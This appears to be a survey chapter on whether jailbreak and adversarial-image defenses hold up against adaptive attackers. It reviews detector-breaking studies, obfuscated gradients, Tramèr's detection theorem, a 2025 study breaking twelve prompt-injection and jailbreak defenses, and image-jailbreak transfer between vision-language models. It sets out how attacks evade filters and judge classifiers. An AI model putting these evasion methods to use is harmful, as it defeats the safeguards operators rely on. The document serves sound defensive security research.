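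## Do these defenses hold against an attacker who knows them?

Most image defenses that researchers have seriously tried to break have failed. The first to fail were defenses for image classifiers, years before anyone jailbroke a vision-language model. Some of them work much like the defenses now proposed against jailbreak images.

### Ten detectors in 2017

By 2017, researchers had made little progress on classifying adversarial images correctly, and many had turned to detecting them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tried to evade ten detectors from seven recent papers. They considered an attacker who didn't know about the detector, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew its design but had no copy of it.

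Six of the ten defenses did much worse than their designers reported even when the attacker didn't know about them, often because the designers had tested them with weak attacks. All ten failed against the fully informed attacker. On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the altered images that evaded the defenses still looked the same as the originals.

One detector used the activity inside the classifier's layers, much as LoD does in a vision-language model. It caught 99 percent of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack that wasn't designed to evade the detector, it caught 81 percent but also flagged 28 percent of harmless pictures. An attack designed to evade it defeated it completely. Blurring, which Oh and colleagues later tried on LLaVA, undid about 80 percent of the weaker attacks that didn't account for it, but gave no protection once the attacker accounted for the blur.

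Some detectors depended on a quirk of the test pictures. One worked well on handwritten digits because those pictures have plain black margins, where the attacks left faint marks. It detected no difference between attacked and ordinary photographs. Another detector relied on attacked pictures being untypical for the network, but on CIFAR-10 the attacked version scored as more typical than the original 80 percent of the time.

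The most successful detector ran the classifier many times with random parts of the network switched off, and flagged pictures whose label kept changing. (JailGuard uses a similar idea when it compares a model's answers across altered copies of an input.) The detector still caught 60 percent of the pictures in Carlini and Wagner's first attack, but a second attack with a better objective succeeded 98 percent of the time. The second attack had to change CIFAR-10 pictures about five times as much as an attack on the undefended classifier, though the changes were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner call this the only one of the ten detectors that they did not completely break. The first attack alone would have made the detector look fairly strong, so when an adaptive attack fails, the reason may simply be that the attack was poor.

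### Defenses that hid the gradient

A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) applied the same scrutiny to defenses that alter the picture or the classifier. The team examined nine defenses, all from a leading machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed protection even against fully informed attackers. Seven of the nine relied on what the team calls obfuscated gradients.

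A defense can obscure the gradient by including a step with no useful gradient, changing the picture at random, or running so many calculations in sequence that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous. The usual search then fails, even though pictures that fool the classifier still exist close to the original. Athalye and colleagues used better estimates of the gradient to break six of the seven defenses completely and the other partly.

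PixelDefend was one of the six defenses. Song and colleagues had thought its repair step involved too long a calculation for an attacker to trace back through. They reported 46 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures attacked with a budget of 8/255, which Athalye and colleagues cut to 9 percent. Cropping and JPEG compression also failed. So did random resizing and padding, with accuracy falling from 32.8 percent to zero. The resizing defense's designers had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible.

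The best survivor was adversarial training, which kept 47 percent accuracy at the same budget. Adding PixelDefend to it brought no further improvement.

Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a test has used too weak an attack. One is that allowing larger changes doesn't make the attack more successful. The DiffPure results on MiniGPT-4 show this sign. At the lowest noise level, 49.8 percent of outputs were toxic with the 16/255 image, but only 33.8 percent with the image made with no limit on changes. An attacker with no limit can also use the 16/255 image, so the true figure for that attacker is at least 49.8 percent. Qi and colleagues made the images without DiffPure in mind, so their results describe an attacker who doesn't know about it.

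### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that, ignoring computing time, detecting an attack on an image is nearly as hard as classifying the image correctly despite the attack. Researchers had generally assumed that detection was easier.

A detector here either assigns a picture to a category or flags it. It is robust at distance ε for an ordinary picture $x$ if it puts $x$ in the right category and, for every picture within distance ε of $x$, either gives the right category or flags the picture. The theorem is that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never flags and is right about every picture within ε/2 of $x$.

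Suppose this classifier receives an attacked picture $\hat{x}$. It runs the detector and, if there is no flag, uses the detector's category. If there is a flag, it searches all the pictures within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, $x'$, and uses the category of that picture instead. The search can't come up empty, because the original $x$ lies within its range. Whatever it finds is close enough to the original for the detector's robustness to apply:

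$$d(x, x') \;\le\; d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

The detector didn't flag $x'$, so it must have given it the right category.

The same argument appears in the theory of error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits every bit three times, so the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver who gets 011 knows something went wrong, whether one bit changed or two. The receiver can guess the original by choosing the nearest valid message, but the guess is right only if one bit changed. The code can therefore detect up to two errors but correct only one. In Tramèr's proof, ordinary pictures correspond to the valid messages, and the attacker's changes correspond to the errors.

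Nobody could run this classifier, because searching all the nearby pictures would take far too long. Tramèr argues that its existence would still be remarkable. The evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited more by a lack of training data than by a lack of computation, and this construction needs no extra data. If a detector's results imply a classifier far better than any that researchers have built, either the designers have made a breakthrough they didn't recognize or the results are wrong.

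Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the claimed results for 12 of them implied implausibly good classifiers. One CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed accuracy of 75 percent against attacks of size 2.9, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. By the theorem, that implies a classifier with 75 percent accuracy at size 1.45, but the best known classifier had 30 percent. Most of the designers had tested only fixed attacks. The theorem's prediction held up well for defenses with mathematical proofs. A provably robust classifier reached 39 percent accuracy at 4/255, and a provably robust detector reached 37 percent at 8/255.

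#### Does the theorem cover jailbreaks?

Tramèr's paper is about classifying images, but its proof can be adapted to jailbreaks by treating the correct response as the category. The correct response is to refuse a harmful request and answer a harmless one. Small changes to an attached image don't alter which response is correct, so the proof still applies to jailbreak images with a perturbation budget.

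The theorem adds less for jailbreak detection than it does for classifiers. Flagging a picture of a dog avoids a mistake, but the user still doesn't learn what the picture shows. Because flagging a harmful request does everything the operator wanted, a detector that reliably catches every jailbreak image within ε is already a robust classifier of harmful and harmless requests at the full distance ε. The theorem adds that the system could in principle answer harmless requests with altered pictures correctly up to ε/2, instead of flagging them.

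So a jailbreak detector has no easier version of the problem to solve, and very high detection rates deserve as much suspicion as those in Tramèr's survey. But choosing between two responses may be easier than choosing among ten or a thousand categories. Tramèr could also compare each claim with years of measurements on robust classifiers, while jailbreak research has no equally established benchmark.

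The theorem is of almost no use for suffixes. It works with any true measure of distance, including the number of tokens that someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one prompt into another. But a 20-token suffix is a distance of 20, and "How do I kill a Python process?" is only a couple of words away from a question that a model should refuse. A detector can't be robust at a distance of 20, because it would have to let the harmless question through while treating it as a possible disguise for the harmful one. Tramèr found a similar flaw in the claims for a detector for handwritten digits, whose designers allowed changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest example of a different digit.

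The theorem also does not cover jailbreak images with no perturbation budget, for the same reason. Erase-and-check can offer a guarantee for suffixes only because it relies on deleting the suffix rather than on distance.

### Adaptive tests on vision-language models

F3, the purifier that adds calculated noise, is one of the few defenses here that its designers tested against an attack meant for a defended vision-language model. Zhang and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5 to make it answer questions about pictures wrongly. The model scored 60 with F3 and 43 with random resizing and padding, the next best defense, compared with 76 on clean pictures. Sharpening the picture with a super-resolution network did worst, at 27. The newer Qwen2.5-VL scored 51 with F3 and 80 on clean pictures.

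There is reason to think a better attack would lower F3's scores. In this test, the attacker's budget for changing the image was 8/255, half the 16/255 allowed in a separate test where the attacker didn't know about F3. LLaVA-1.5 scored only 55 in that separate test, so F3 did better against the informed attacker, presumably because of the smaller budget. The informed attacker's search also ran for only 20 rounds, while Athalye and colleagues used at least 100.

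A captioning test has a similar weakness. The attack caused a rather mild loss, lowering the undefended model's score from 154.5 to 99.5, whereas the attacks that Fu and colleagues used on LLaVA-1.5 lowered that model's caption score to 4 or less. F3 raised the score to 116.5, recovering about a third of the loss.

Zhang and colleagues left DiffPure out of their adaptive comparison and jailbreaks out of all their tests. Jain and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody had yet broken DiffPure, but they also cited two analyses suggesting that it was insecure and just took a lot of computation to attack. Fu and colleagues tested their purifier, DiffCAP, against an attacker who knew about it, but only for attacks that cause wrong captions. Their jailbreak test used Qi and colleagues' standard attack.

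The other jailbreak results for images, which are the success rates for blurring and heavy compression on LLaVA and the detection rates for CIDER, JailGuard and LoD, also come from attacks that took no account of the defense. They help predict what happens when somebody downloads an existing jailbreak image and uploads it, but not when somebody makes a new one with the defense in mind. The 2017 defenses most similar to blurring, JailGuard and LoD all failed, but jailbreaking a language model is harder than fooling a small classifier, so today's versions may have a better chance.

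Many of these tests also use the same attack, which Qi and colleagues published in 2023, and it may work poorly on newer models. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) used it on a newer model, Qwen2-VL, with full access to the model. Qwen2-VL then complied with about 1 percent of harmful requests, compared with 18 percent without an attack. A later method that optimizes an image and a piece of text together reached 98 percent on the same model. A defense that stops only the 2023 images could therefore leave Qwen2-VL exposed.

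### Twelve text defenses in 2025

Text defenses had a better reputation than image defenses, partly because Jain and colleagues had found them hard to get around. Their test of retokenization shows that such a finding can mean little, because their adaptive attack did worse than ordinary suffixes made without considering the defense. At the best dropout rate, the adaptive attack worked on 11 percent of requests to Vicuna, while the ordinary suffixes, which an informed attacker could also have used, worked on 52 percent.

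In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations tested 12 recent text defenses against much stronger attacks (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). They used automated search, language models trained to write attacks, and a public contest with more than 500 participants. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defenses, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

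Some of the defenses add instructions to the prompt, for instance by repeating the user's request after any untrusted text. Two of these had let through as little as 1 percent of a standard set of attacks, but more than 95 percent of the adaptive attacks succeeded. Training a model on known attacks did no better. The attack success rate against one such model rose from 2 to 96 percent, and against another, trained specifically to resist jailbreaks, it reached 100 percent.

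Separate filter models were slightly harder to defeat. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against three of them and 71 percent of the time against PIGuard. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office messages, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also have flagged a lot of harmless text. The remaining defenses relied on a secret, such as a hidden test question that a manipulated model would get wrong, and they also failed.

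Only two of the 12 defenses were mainly for stopping jailbreaks. The other ten deal with prompt injection, where a third party plants instructions in text that the model reads for someone else. None of the 12 was a perplexity filter or a version of SmoothLLM, and none dealt with images. The results are strong evidence against trusting tests that use fixed attacks, but weaker evidence about any particular defense outside the 12.

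These results came mainly from human attackers and other language models, not from text optimizers like GCG. Nasr and colleagues still consider gradient-based attacks on text unreliable and recommend attacks that work directly with readable text. Human attackers did best. On a selection of the tasks, the contest participants collectively succeeded on every one, while automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time. Jain and colleagues had expected the security of language models to depend on whether someone built a much better optimizer, but these attacks succeeded without one.

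Nasr and colleagues describe filters as easy to deploy and able to stop unsophisticated attacks, but too limited to serve as the whole defense. They also warn that the classifiers that judge a model's answers are open to the same kind of manipulation, which matters for operators who rely on a model such as Llama Guard to check responses. Paid testers found only one serious vulnerability in Anthropic's two-stage classifiers, which shows that a text defense can hold up better than these 12 did, at least on a narrow range of subjects.

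### How much does secrecy protect?

Real attackers seldom have a copy of a commercial model or its filters, so Jain and colleagues prefer grey-box tests. They point out that Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID are secure largely because their models are secret.

Jain and colleagues also value defenses that only make attacks take more computation, but Athalye and colleagues write that a defense is no more robust if it makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one. Nasr and colleagues similarly refuse to call a defense secure if a day on a GPU cluster can defeat it. The two sides are partly answering different questions. An operator who wants fewer successful attacks next month gains something from a defense that takes a day to break. The gain is smaller if the attacker has to do the work only once, and a single jailbreak image can be reused by many people for many requests.

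Keeping the filter secret seems to help only a little. Carlini and Wagner tested an attacker who knew the design of a digit detector but had no copy of it. The attacker trained a substitute on separate data and made pictures that fooled it, and 98 percent of them also fooled the real system. Attacks on MELON, one of the defenses with a hidden test, succeeded 76 percent of the time when the attacker knew nothing about how it worked and 95 percent when the attacker knew everything. The automated attacks on the filter models had the advantage of seeing the filter's confidence score after every attempt, which a commercial service could withhold. But people in the contest also got past those filters, and they succeeded in all the tests even when they had little information.

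Keeping the vision-language model itself secret may protect much better against jailbreak images, because an outsider has to make the image on another model and hope that it transfers. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) found almost no transfer among more than 40 open models. But in February 2026, Cui and colleagues reported that an image made on one open model, together with some added wording, raised compliance on five others from 6 to 52 percent.

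Schaeffer and colleagues tried hard to make jailbreak images that transfer between models. Each image worked on the model it was made for, whether or not that model had safety training, but failed on other models with the same vision encoder or language model. Making one image for eight models was no harder than making it for one, but the image still failed on a ninth. The team stresses that these failures don't prove transferable images are impossible.

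Images did work across some closely related models. When two models started out identical and one received some additional training data, an image made for the first raised the second's score for harmful and useful answers from about 15 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, compared with about 87.5 percent on the first model. Images made for eight close relatives of a target worked on it almost as well as images made using the target itself. This should worry a company that trains an open vision-language model a little further and keeps the result private, because attackers can download the original and make relatives of their own. However, the images failed completely on one close relative that differed only in having an extra stage of training, and nobody has a good definition of how similar two models must be for an image to work on both.

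The jump from 6 to 52 percent makes the 2026 result look stronger than it is. Part of the increase came from the wording. Four of the other models answered 25 percent of the requests when given the wording without the image, and 58 percent when the image was added. On three commercial models, average compliance rose from 20 to 32 percent. These were small, inexpensive models from 2024 and 2025, and judging by the percentages, each received only about 50 requests. The older methods transferred poorly in the same tests, though they raised compliance on a few models. The combined image and text that had worked on 98 percent of requests to Qwen2-VL worked on an average of 20 percent with the five other open models, which answered about twice as many of the same requests when there was no attack.

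Cui and colleagues' images also look different from the ones in most defense tests. They have no perturbation budget, and they contain visible patterns that resemble writing. The team thinks these patterns transfer because all kinds of vision-language models learn to read text in pictures. If that is right, an outsider's best jailbreak image may be easier to detect than a photograph of a panda with tiny changes, but harder to purify, since a purifier that preserves writing for honest users could also preserve these patterns.
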